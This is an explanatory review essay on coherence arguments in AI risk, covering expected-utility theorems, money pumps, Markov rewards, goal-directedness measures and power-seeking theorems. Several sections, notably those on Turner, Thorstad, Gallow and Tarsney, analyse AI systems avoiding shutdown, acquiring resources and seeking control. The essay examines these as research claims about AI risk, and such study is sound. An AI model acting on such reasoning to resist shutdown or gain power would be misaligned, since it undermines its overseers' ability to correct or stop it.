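The philosopher Adam Bales divided the argument into three premises in 2023 and rejected all of them:

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, someone could lead an agent that violates it into a guaranteed loss through a series of trades.
- Avoidance: an AI with roughly human-level abilities or better will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that such an AI will act as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

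Bales rejects informativeness for much the same reason as Shah, and shows that the problem affects even the money pump, the standard example of irrational behaviour. An agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. These trades can be rational if the agent cares about which food it has at which time. Suppose it assigns 10 units of utility to having a banana at one o'clock, 10 to having a carrot at two and 10 to having an apple at three, and none to any other combination. It then makes all three trades because they bring it 30 units, which is more than the three pennies are worth to it if a penny is worth less than 10 units.

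This explanation might be true of some agents, such as a cook who needs each ingredient at a different time. But we can't use it to predict what an agent like this will do at four o'clock until we specify what it wants then.

Bales concludes that we have to restrict the utility functions we may attribute to an AI before we can learn anything from the claim. We also have to restrict the probabilities we attribute to it, since bizarre beliefs can explain bizarre behaviour just as well. For example, we might have evidence that advanced AI will have goals that cover long periods and are hard to satisfy. A utility function that gives 1 for every game of chess won, whenever and wherever it is played, would represent such a goal. An agent with that goal may well want resources and survival.

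This repair removes much of the argument's appeal. Its supporters hoped to predict the behaviour of advanced AI from almost no assumptions, but now they first need to know a good deal about the AI's goals. Bales suggests that this knowledge may be more useful than the expected-utility model. He would still keep the model, but use it alongside others, such as game theory and less formal ideas about goals.

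### Violations that no money pump punishes

Even if it were informative to say that an agent maximises expected utility, we would need a reason to think that an agent that avoids sure losses must do so. Bales questions whether such an agent must satisfy the continuity axiom, as expected utility maximisers do. Someone who refuses to drive to the shops because of a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian violates continuity, but it is not obvious how anyone could exploit this to impose a sure loss on them.

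The nearest thing to a money pump involves an agent that will not accept any risk of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of that outcome, a 1% risk, or a risk of one in a billion. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though paying may seem foolish. Bales calls the agent "quasi-exploited".

Bales sees three ways to respond. We could claim that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation too, but he doubts it. An AI that cares about suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers might reasonably pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of infinitely many people suffering. A swindler who promised it infinite benefits for £100 couldn't easily exploit it, because it could ask whether some other use of the £100 was more likely to produce them. We could instead give up continuity and use a more general mathematical model,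 but that model would rule out less. Or we could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and remember that we made it. Bales thinks this third option is worth taking seriously.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, finds a larger gap in the argument, at the assumption of completeness. AI safety researchers often claim that theorems show that an agent will sometimes choose a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none shows this.

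Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to expected utility, and Savage's theorem derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, but neither theorem concerns losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they apply to beliefs. In an example from Arbital, someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They would value a gamble that pays 0.8 apples on either result at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they would give up a whole apple for it. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but it doesn't restrict what the person prefers.

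The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky believes is the real argument for expected utility, comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to every possible situation. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley argues that an agent can choose between two options without preferring either or being indifferent between them, so the fact that an agent must choose something does not show that its preferences are complete. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you do not prefer one to the other. If you were indifferent, you would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But you may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps violates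 completeness.

In a money pump for these preferences, you might start with the egg and a dollar. You do not prefer them to the album, so you may swap them for the album. You do not prefer the album to the egg alone, so you may then swap the album for the egg, which leaves you a dollar poorer. However, your preferences permit each swap without requiring it. You can avoid the loss by never choosing something you like less than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you would then keep the album, which would not go against any of your preferences.

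Thornley argues that agents can always follow this rule without acting against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can predict their own later choices. If they don't know which trades are coming, we can blame any loss on their ignorance. This also affects the arguments for the other axioms, because the money pumps for them in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* assume complete preferences.

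Thornley's rule needs a supplement for some sequences of trades. Suppose you have the egg, and someone offers you the album for it. If you accept, they will then offer you the egg and a dollar for the album. John Wentworth, another AI researcher, proposed that an agent should trade only for things it strictly prefers. Such an agent refuses the album and misses the free dollar. Thornley's rule, read literally, also permits this, because you have not yet turned anything down when you refuse the album. But your preferences allow you to look ahead and plan both trades.

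### Replies to Thornley

Thornley's post drew many objections. In the comments, Shah said that a theorem does show that an agent must fit some expected-utility function if it has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies. Thornley agreed, and the remaining disagreement was about whether earlier authors had made an error by leaving out completeness. Even this version of the theorem seems slightly too strong if Bales is right about continuity. The person who refuses any risk of killing someone can have complete preferences, and nobody has shown how to lead that person into a sure loss.

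Gustafsson objected that Thornley's rule is irrational. Once you have the album, you can no longer have the egg and the dollar together. You can only keep the album or take the egg alone, and having once had something better than the egg is no reason to refuse it. Gustafsson defends this with decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen.

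Thornley replied that the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI will do, and that an AI might follow the rule whether or not doing so is rational. Most people let the past affect their choices, and an AI could have a better memory than they do. The reply seems right as far as the prediction goes, because if the rule protects an agent from losing money, pressure to avoid losses gives the agent no reason to abandon it.

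Other commenters suggested that an agent following the rule would end up with complete preferences in practice. After you give up the egg and the dollar for the album, you will always refuse to swap the album for the egg alone, just as if you preferred the album. Thornley accepted that the gaps in the agent's preferences close as it turns down more options. But for every gap to close, the agent must turn down a wide range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

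When someone asked whether an outside observer could detect a gap, Thornley described a test. Suppose we already know that an agent prefers the egg and a dollar to the egg alone. We see it choose the egg over the album, and later swap the egg for the album, so it does not strictly prefer either. We then offer it the egg and a dollar for the album. If it were indifferent between the two, it would accept, so if it refuses, it has a gap. Thornley acknowledged that the test works only if we set aside Shah's construction. If "the album at noon" and "the album at one o'clock" may count as different outcomes, a utility function will fit these choices too. Whether an agent's preferences are complete is therefore an empirical question only after we have decided what counts as the same outcome.

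Oliver Habryka, who thought completeness a reasonable assumption, challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that did not seem stupid. Others suggested that developers might train an AI to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, so that it keeps whatever it has and refuses trades in both directions. Another suggestion was that an AI might leave gaps in its preferences because comparing everything with everything else would take a hundred times as much thinking. If it filled the gaps arbitrarily to save time, it could create cycles, which really would expose it to money pumps. These designs are plausible, but nobody in the discussion pointed to a working system of this kind.

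### Whether capable systems avoid sure losses

Bales's remaining premise is that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and he sees some reason to believe it. Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, customers and investors drop the less capable ones, and AI increasingly helps with development. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these pressures should tend to remove them.

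But successful organisations can have exploitable preferences. Suppose three company directors are choosing between sites in Leeds, York and Hull. The first ranks them Hull, Leeds, York. The second ranks them Leeds, York, Hull, and the third York, Hull, Leeds. By two votes to one, the board prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds. Each director is consistent, but the board's preferences are circular. Companies face fierce competition and still use majority votes, so either the inconsistency does them little harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals satisfy the axioms at least approximately, while people violate them. More intelligent agents may have more complicated preferences, with more opportunities for inconsistency.

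He treats these comparisons as suggestive rather than decisive, which seems fair, since a board is a group and an AI may be built quite differently. His main argument weighs the benefits of satisfying the axioms against the drawbacks. An exploitable preference does harm only if something exploits it. A swindler would have to know about the preference, want to take advantage of it and have the right things to trade. Such a swindler could also cheat a perfectly consistent agent by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market.

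Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers who spend effort on removing cycles cannot spend the same effort on teaching the AI about finance, which might protect it better. Calculating expected utilities becomes unmanageable if the AI distinguishes too many possible states of the world. It can simplify the calculation by describing the world more coarsely, but then it ignores differences that might matter.

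An AI with cyclic preferences may also have a reason to keep the cycle when it designs its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give its successor transitive preferences, it has to reverse or remove one of these. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, the successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, even though the original AI prefers C.

Bales thinks the disadvantages of complete immunity to money pumps probably outweigh the benefits. He is left with the weaker claim that pressure to perform well will push advanced AI closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise be. The effect should be strongest in situations the AI meets often and in those where someone is likely to exploit it. An AI that trades with people every day may therefore become very hard to exploit in its trades while remaining inconsistent about matters that never come up.

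### Advice for agents that already have goals

Many people on both sides now read the coherence argument as a conditional claim. If an agent already cares about outcomes in the world, the theorems describe how it should choose between uncertain prospects. They do not show that an agent will care about such outcomes. One reviewer of Shah's post thinks this is all Yudkowsky ever meant. Shah points out that Omohundro's paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, so Omohundro assumed goals.

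Suppose an AI runs a delivery company and wants to deliver as many parcels as possible with a fixed supply of fuel and drivers' time. If it spends an extra hour on one route to save one litre of fuel, and burns three extra litres on another to save an hour, it could reverse both choices, save two litres in the same total time, and deliver more. The theorems show why its planning is flawed, but only because it cares how many parcels arrive. An AI that only follows the instruction "turn left at every junction" would use a great deal of fuel without losing anything it cared about.

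Grace takes an intermediate position, arguing against Shah that coherence does create a force towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts qualifies this by saying that there is some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, if it is slightly goal-directed to begin with. For example, if the delivery AI cares about parcels but has a few habits that waste fuel, it has a reason to drop those habits, unlike the AI that turns left, and it will then pursue deliveries more effectively.

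This pressure does not determine which goals an agent ends up with. As Arbital points out, someone with circular preferences about three pizza toppings could adopt any of six strict rankings, and each would stop the losses. An AI with conflicting aims could likewise become consistent by giving up either the aims that make it dangerous or the ones that restrain it.

Concluding from the theorems that advanced AI would be dangerous therefore requires a separate reason to expect that it will care about outcomes in the world. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons, including that people will want systems that get things done. A later commenter under his post adds that training would remove preferences for going in circles. Both are predictions about what people will build and how they will train it, which no theorem about preferences can establish.

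## Which restrictions on outcomes make the claim testable

A testable claim rules something out, and for simple choices we can count how much. Suppose an agent chooses once between each pair of three fruits: apple or banana, banana or cherry, apple or cherry. Each choice has two possible results, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Three fruits can be ranked in six orders, and each order matches one pattern. The other two patterns are circular, such as choosing apple over banana, banana over cherry, and cherry over apple. The claim that the agent ranks the fruits therefore rules out two of the eight patterns. With more options, it rules out a much larger share.

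| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

These counts assume that an apple is the same outcome whatever else is on offer. If we instead count an apple offered with a banana as a different outcome from an apple offered with a cherry, and do the same for the other fruits, the three fruits become six outcomes. Each of the six appears in only one choice, so no two choices can conflict, and all eight patterns fit a ranking. The same happens with ten options and 45 choices, so how we describe the outcomes determines whether the claim rules out almost every pattern or none.

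Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several ways to restrict outcomes, or the utility functions over them. Each restriction gives the claim some content but also excludes some agents that seem sensible.

### Leaving out the act and the menu

One restriction is that an outcome can't include the act that produced it or the options the agent rejected. Filipović's proposal for human choices, that an outcome should be something a person can get regardless of the alternatives, excludes the rejected options. The restriction restores the counts in the table. It also rules out the function Shah used to fit every policy, which gives a point for each act the policy selects.

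Some agents' choices depend on the acts themselves as well as the outcomes. Suppose a trading program always makes the most profitable legal trade. If a legal and an illegal trade would leave it with the same bank balance, it always makes the legal one. The program is consistent and useful, but no function over bank balances explains this choice. An AI assistant that never lies and a polite guest who won't take the largest slice of cake also choose partly by the act.

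Preferences about acts also matter to predictions of danger. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that an AI might dislike seeking power and so refuse to seek it even when power would help it achieve its other goals. He suggests that this may not change which choice is more likely, because if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. This is reasonable if we know nothing, but developers know something about an AI's preferences because they can train it to avoid certain acts.

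The restriction is also easy to get around if an outcome can include a sequence of states. A robot's twitches are acts, but they move its arm through a series of positions, which are states of the world. A function that rewards that exact sequence of positions fits the twitching perfectly, so the argument about AI risk has the same problem it had with Shah's function.

### Counting only states of the world

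A stricter rule lets utility depend on states of the world but not on the history that led to them. Researchers usually assume something similar in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. They assume that the rewards are "Markov", meaning that a reward can depend on the current state, and perhaps on the current act, but not on anything earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can express with Markov rewards.

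One task that rewards cannot express is to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose a robot visits two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and has to press a different colour in each room, in either order. Each button earns a fixed number of points, and red-then-blue and blue-then-red earn 10 points each. Between them, these two sequences use all four buttons once, so the buttons are worth 20 points in total. Red-then-red and blue-then-blue also use all four buttons once, so their scores must add up to 20 too, and at least one of them earns 10 or more. No set of rewards can make both right sequences score higher than both wrong ones.

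"Always move in the same direction" fails for a similar reason. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere both earn the maximum, then north and east are both best moves from every square, so a zigzag also earns the maximum. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition. For any Markov reward, each state has a list of best actions, and a policy is best if and only if it chooses from that list in every state. So no Markov reward can make it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because always playing rock would do just as well.

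These failures are common. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. They varied both the environments and the sets, and under almost all the conditions they tried, some sets matched no reward. Sets were less likely to match a reward when their policies were less alike.

So Markov rewards cannot express some behaviour that most people would call purposeful. Yet they can still fit the twitching robot's behaviour if the reward may depend on the action. The definition of the state also affects what they can express. If the state includes the direction of the last move, a reward for moving in that direction again expresses "always move in the same direction".

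Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, remove all rewards along the way, so that only the state at some final time has value. They prove that some policies then maximise no utility function except the trivial one that values all final states equally. Their example is a policy that always stays in its current state even though it could move to any other. Staying in A maximises utility only if A is at least as good as B, and staying in B requires the reverse, so all states must have the same value.

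The general proof works backwards from the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from state $s$ at time $t$. Then

$$V_t(s) = \max_{s'} V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states the agent can move to next. Suppose the policy moves to A in one place when it could have moved to B, and at the same time step moves to B in another place when it could have moved to A. For both moves to be best, A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. If ties like this connect all the final states, only the trivial function fits. Otherwise some other function does.

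Restricting what utility can depend on can rule out nearly all of the lamp machine's possible behavior. The machine receives ten red or green signals, one before each setting of the lamp, so there are 1,024 possible strings of signals. Since the last setting can be on or off after each string, there are $2^{1024}$ possible patterns for the last setting. If utility depends only on whether the lamp is on at the end, just two patterns fit a strict preference, namely always on and always off. If the final state also includes the last signal, four patterns fit, because the preferred setting can depend on whether that signal was red or green. If the final state includes a log of all ten signals, every pattern fits.

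A rule that restricts outcomes to states rules out nothing if the state contains a full record of the past. Wentworth and Lorell accept a similar point. They say that any policy would be optimal if rewards at earlier steps could be chosen freely, and that coherence is about utility "over some specific stuff". They compare this to electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges would produce it, so the laws of electricity do not restrict the field where there are charges, but they restrict it a great deal in a vacuum. Similarly, their theorem restricts how an agent acts when the things it cares about are still far in the future.

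The theorem applies only to a world without chance, in which the agent can always see the current state. It also excludes agents that care how an outcome came about, such as a person who objects to a lie even if it left no trace.

This restriction strengthens the argument about AI risk, because an agent that cares about a distant final state often has a reason to keep its influence until then. But the theorem does not determine which final states an agent prefers. An AI could rank "I am off and the operators are in charge" above every other final state and still satisfy the theorem. A reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* also asked why we should expect a superintelligent AI's utility function to come from the restricted set, which the theorem assumes and cannot show.

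### Requiring a simple description

Shah's utility function looks like cheating partly because it has to encode the entire policy. We could therefore accept a utility function only if it lets us describe the behaviour more briefly. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes calling a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected-utility maximiser.

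The twitching robot fails this test because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the whole world and then selects the act with the same consequences as a twitch. The comment also covers how much work a prediction takes. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code by hand, but it is usually better to ask which move we would make if we wanted to win.

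Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people without technical training understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptop is trying to do something, but they shouldn't worry that it will take over the world. One commenter answered that a mouse also passes the test without being dangerous, and that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser our best model describes. Another doubted that the test would help with a proposed AI design, because we would first have to work out what the AI would do and then compare this with what various maximisers would do. If we knew what the AI would do, we could just check whether it would deceive us.

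Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper problem with simplicity. They explain an agent's behaviour with a reward function $R$, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy. The pair fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. If any planner is allowed, every reward function can be paired with a planner to fit any policy.

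A chess player who keeps losing may want to win and be bad at chess, or may want to lose and be good at it. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, so the two predict the same moves. Reversing both takes very little code, so the explanations are almost equally simple, even though they attribute opposite goals to the player.

Three other pairs fit any policy but tell us nothing about what the agent wants:

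- The reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and outputs $\pi$.
- The reward is 1 for each act that $\pi$ selects and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the act with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for each act that $\pi$ selects and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the act with the lowest immediate reward.

A preference for simple explanations does not exclude these pairs. Take any pair that fits, including the true one. We can compute $\pi$ from it by applying the planner to the reward, and then use $\pi$ to build any of the three with a few more lines of code. Each is therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits. (The length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, so the result holds only for languages without such tricks.)

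Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most of us would find sensible is more complicated than these three, because it has to specify exactly how the person is irrational. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the digits of their social security numbers, can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include that difference. They do not prove this conjecture, but the reversed pair is enough to show that simplicity cannot separate a goal from a mistake.

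The test in the comment on Shah avoids the reversed pair by assuming that the agent is a maximiser, but it does not avoid the second pair on the list. If a short program plays chess by looking for checkmate, "maximise the number of times you make the move this program would make" is only slightly longer. We can prefer the goal of checkmate by a clear margin only if we say that utility depends on positions rather than moves. This restricts what counts as an outcome, and the restriction does not follow from a preference for simplicity.

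Requiring a simple utility function can also exclude real goals. If an AI cared about everything that people care about, its utility function might be very long. A simple goal, such as "be switched off by noon", also need not be dangerous.

### Using one function for many situations

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a kitchen and the right one to an office, and the robot goes left. It may prefer the kitchen, or it may just turn left. If we swap the rooms, a robot that prefers the kitchen will turn right, and one that just turns left will end up in the office.

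Three rooms make three pairs, and we can arrange each pair behind the doors in two ways. The robot's choices across these six layouts can form 64 patterns, and only six of them fit a ranking of the rooms. If we used just one layout for each pair, six patterns out of eight would fit, so the extra layouts make the claim that the robot ranks the rooms much easier to refute. But this works only if we count a room as the same outcome whichever door it is behind. If "the kitchen on the left" and "the kitchen on the right" count as different outcomes, a robot that always turns left has a consistent ranking too.

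Abel and colleagues prove that a task can match a Markov reward in each of several environments even though no single Markov reward works in all of them. A researcher who studied only one of these environments could conclude that the agent was maximising a reward, but studying all of them would rule out any fixed Markov reward. For a finite set of small environments, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a shared reward if one exists.

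Earlier work that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss suggests that if an agent always acts optimally, we can work out its reward function by observing it in a wide enough range of environments. Only the zero and the unit of the reward scale remain arbitrary. But if agents can make systematic mistakes, a robot that always enters the office might want to enter the kitchen and reliably choose the wrong door. Observing it in more layouts would not help, because the same mistake could explain its choice in each of them.

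Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some assumptions about wants or rationality that behaviour alone cannot justify. They point out that people must already share such assumptions, since we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational. For the robot, a modest assumption may be enough. We could ask it to fetch something from the kitchen. If it then finds the right door in every layout, it seems far-fetched to say that it gets confused only when acting on its own preferences.

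This restriction can exclude an agent whose goals depend on its situation. An assistant that books flights for one user and cancels them for another looks inconsistent if the outcomes are "booked" and "cancelled". If the outcomes include whether the user got what they asked for, one function fits both actions. But we can find this out only if that outcome is already on the list.

The argument about AI risk is strongest here, because the worry is about an AI that brings about the same result even when people try to stop it. If the robot still gets to the kitchen after we swap the rooms, lock the door and stand in its way, we learn something about how it responds to interference, but less about how it would respond to an off switch unless we test that too.

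### Assuming a typical utility function

The other restrictions limit which utility functions are allowed, but some of the allowed functions are harmless. Another approach is to ask what most utility functions would lead an agent to do. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner uses optimal policies as a model of highly intelligent agents and says these policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions.

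Suppose an AI maximizes its long-run average reward and can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being off. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and being off has the highest reward in six of them. The AI therefore avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the cases. This result comes only from counting the assignments, so it doesn't depend on the sizes of the rewards.

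Turner and colleagues generalise this with a definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent can collect from state $s$ onwards under reward function $R$, where each step multiplies the weight of a reward by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the current state's reward, which the agent gets anyway, and averages over possible reward functions. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most rearrangements of the rewards.

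The first version of the theory guaranteed only that at least half the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters in a toy environment. It also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over states would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems do not show that AI systems will disempower humanity. One of his objections is about how we count states. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the AI can move between but never leave. If there are 97 dream states and three others, an AI that maximizes average reward will settle in Dreamland under 97% of the ways to rearrange rewards among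 the states. By this reasoning, we could make most AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland.

A defender of the theorems could answer that an intelligent AI would see that the dream states hardly differ and value them all about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but points out that a defender who gives it abandons the counting argument. If we may treat 97 states as one because they are alike, we can no longer predict what the AI will do from the number of states. A defender could also count only differences that affected the AI's rewards in training. That seems reasonable, but we would then have to know how the AI was trained.

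Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the values it could easily have had. Suppose Thorstad assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out honest. His upbringing did not assign the numbers at random, and neither does an AI's training. So the fraction of rearrangements that would make an AI dangerous is not the probability that it will be dangerous, though training could still produce bad values.

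In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has randomly selected desires about how the whole world should be. He finds that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later, but would have no general bias towards survival, acquiring resources or improving her own mind. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to stop and do any of these things.

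These biases can be small. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, while B and C are each a coin toss between two other worlds, and we draw the values of the five worlds independently from the same bell curve. B and C each average the values of two worlds, so A is more likely than either to be extremely good or extremely bad. Sia chooses A about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also disputes the bias towards preserving desires, and argues that rationality about means does not require an agent to keep its goals.

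Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to have a given value, that every utility function is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. An agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries over outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to take the first option. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent is practically certain to take the option with the larger set.

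Tarsney thinks this partly vindicates the claim that most agents would want to survive. An agent that no longer exists cannot act, and an agent that survives could also choose not to act, so survival seems to include every possibility that death does. This assumes that being off leads to the same outcomes as being on but idle. If an agent's desires can be about anything in the world, as Sia's can, it may want to be off, and it cannot satisfy that desire by staying on and doing nothing. The disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney about survival therefore depends partly on how outcomes are described.

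Tarsney also proves that we cannot always say which of two options gives an agent more power. For example, suppose there are eight possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate one outcome and gives the other seven equal chances. The other option lets it raise one outcome's chance to 30% and leaves the remaining seven at 10% each.

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one to 30% |
|---|---|---|
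| Values seven outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and seven at 0 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. We cannot predict what a random agent will choose until we know which kind is more common.

Predictions are easier when an AI could gain almost complete control. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome would be in a good position whatever it wanted, so most expected-utility maximisers would find such control tempting. Exceptions include agents that already expect to get most of what they want, and those that would have to take large risks to gain control. Tarsney concludes that the theory is less useful for predicting what happens in a world where many agents compete and none can gain much control. He does not argue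 that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

### Choosing the restriction in advance

None of these restrictions keeps the claim testable if we can relax it after seeing the behaviour. Suppose someone says that an agent ranks four options, except that the value of one option may depend on what else is on offer. If they name that option beforehand, the agent's choices among the other three still have to fit a ranking. Six of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices among those three do, and the three choices that involve the exception can go either way. So 6 × 8 = 48 of the 64 possible patterns fit, and the claim rules out the other 16.

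A claim that allows one exception rules out nothing if we can choose the exception afterwards, because all 64 patterns then fit. Four options form four groups of three, and at most two of these groups can contain a circle, so we can always find an option to set aside so that the other three fit a ranking.

Announcing a restriction in advance makes a claim testable, but it does not give us a reason to believe the claim or care about it. The claim that an AI's utility depends only on where the mouse pointer ends up would be easy to test, but we would have no reason to expect it to be true. To support a restriction, we need evidence from somewhere other than the choices we want to explain. For example, an AI's choices are unlikely to depend on a difference it cannot detect. If training rewarded the AI when its finished code passed tests, we have some reason to try utility functions over finished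 code before utility functions over keystrokes. And if a function predicted the AI's choices in last month's tests, we have a reason to use the same function this month.

The argument about AI risk also has to keep to one restriction throughout. If utility can depend on anything in an AI's history, a capable AI certainly maximises expected utility for some function, but we can't infer that it will seek resources. If utility can depend only on the state of the world in ten years, many utility functions do give an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but we need evidence that the AI's choices today depend on how the world will be then.

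## How goal-directedness is measured from behaviour

Once researchers have decided which utility functions to consider, they need a way to measure how well each one fits an agent. Few agents always choose the best option, and an agent that chooses at random will sometimes choose it by luck. Most proposed measures start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

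Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to make such predictions. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the system is made of. From the design stance, we assume that the system works as its designer intended. We can expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set, for example, even if we don't know what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict that a chess program won't take our knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

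Dennett holds that any system we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. But the stance works a little on almost anything. An electrician once explained to him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path. So a useful measure has to show how much assuming a goal improves our predictions.

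### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation describes how a system responds to each input, and an "agent" explanation describes what the system is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is easier to explain as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a huge list of numbers.

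To turn this into a number, Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of explanation equal probability at the start and update with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{P(\text{path} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{path} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{path} \mid \text{device})}.$$

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. That gives 24 possible inputs with four possible responses to each, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices that always respond the same way to the same input. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons, and it usually takes a shortest path but makes mistakes at an unknown rate.

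When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation predicted its path hundreds of millions of times better than the agent explanation did. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation predicted the path about 900 times better. The agent explanation also predicted the path better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a device would rarely have reached a balloon that was so hard to get to.

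In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues required each agent to keep a single goal, the analysis strongly favoured the device explanation. When they let agents occasionally switch goals, it strongly favoured the agent explanation. The path was the same both times, so the result depended on which agents they considered. Reaching balloons was also the only kind of goal they included. The triangle counted as a device when it turned at every wall, but adding "avoid walls" to the possible goals might have changed that result.

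The result also depends on which devices are on the list. If the list includes every possible computer program, some of the devices contain a general-purpose planner, and that planner with a goal added behaves exactly like an agent. The device explanation is then longer only by the length of the planner, which does not grow however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. They accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge, and they call their definition of agency relative.

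### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random choice instead of with a rival mechanical explanation. In the simplest version of their mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes one way or the other. They calculate its score in four steps:

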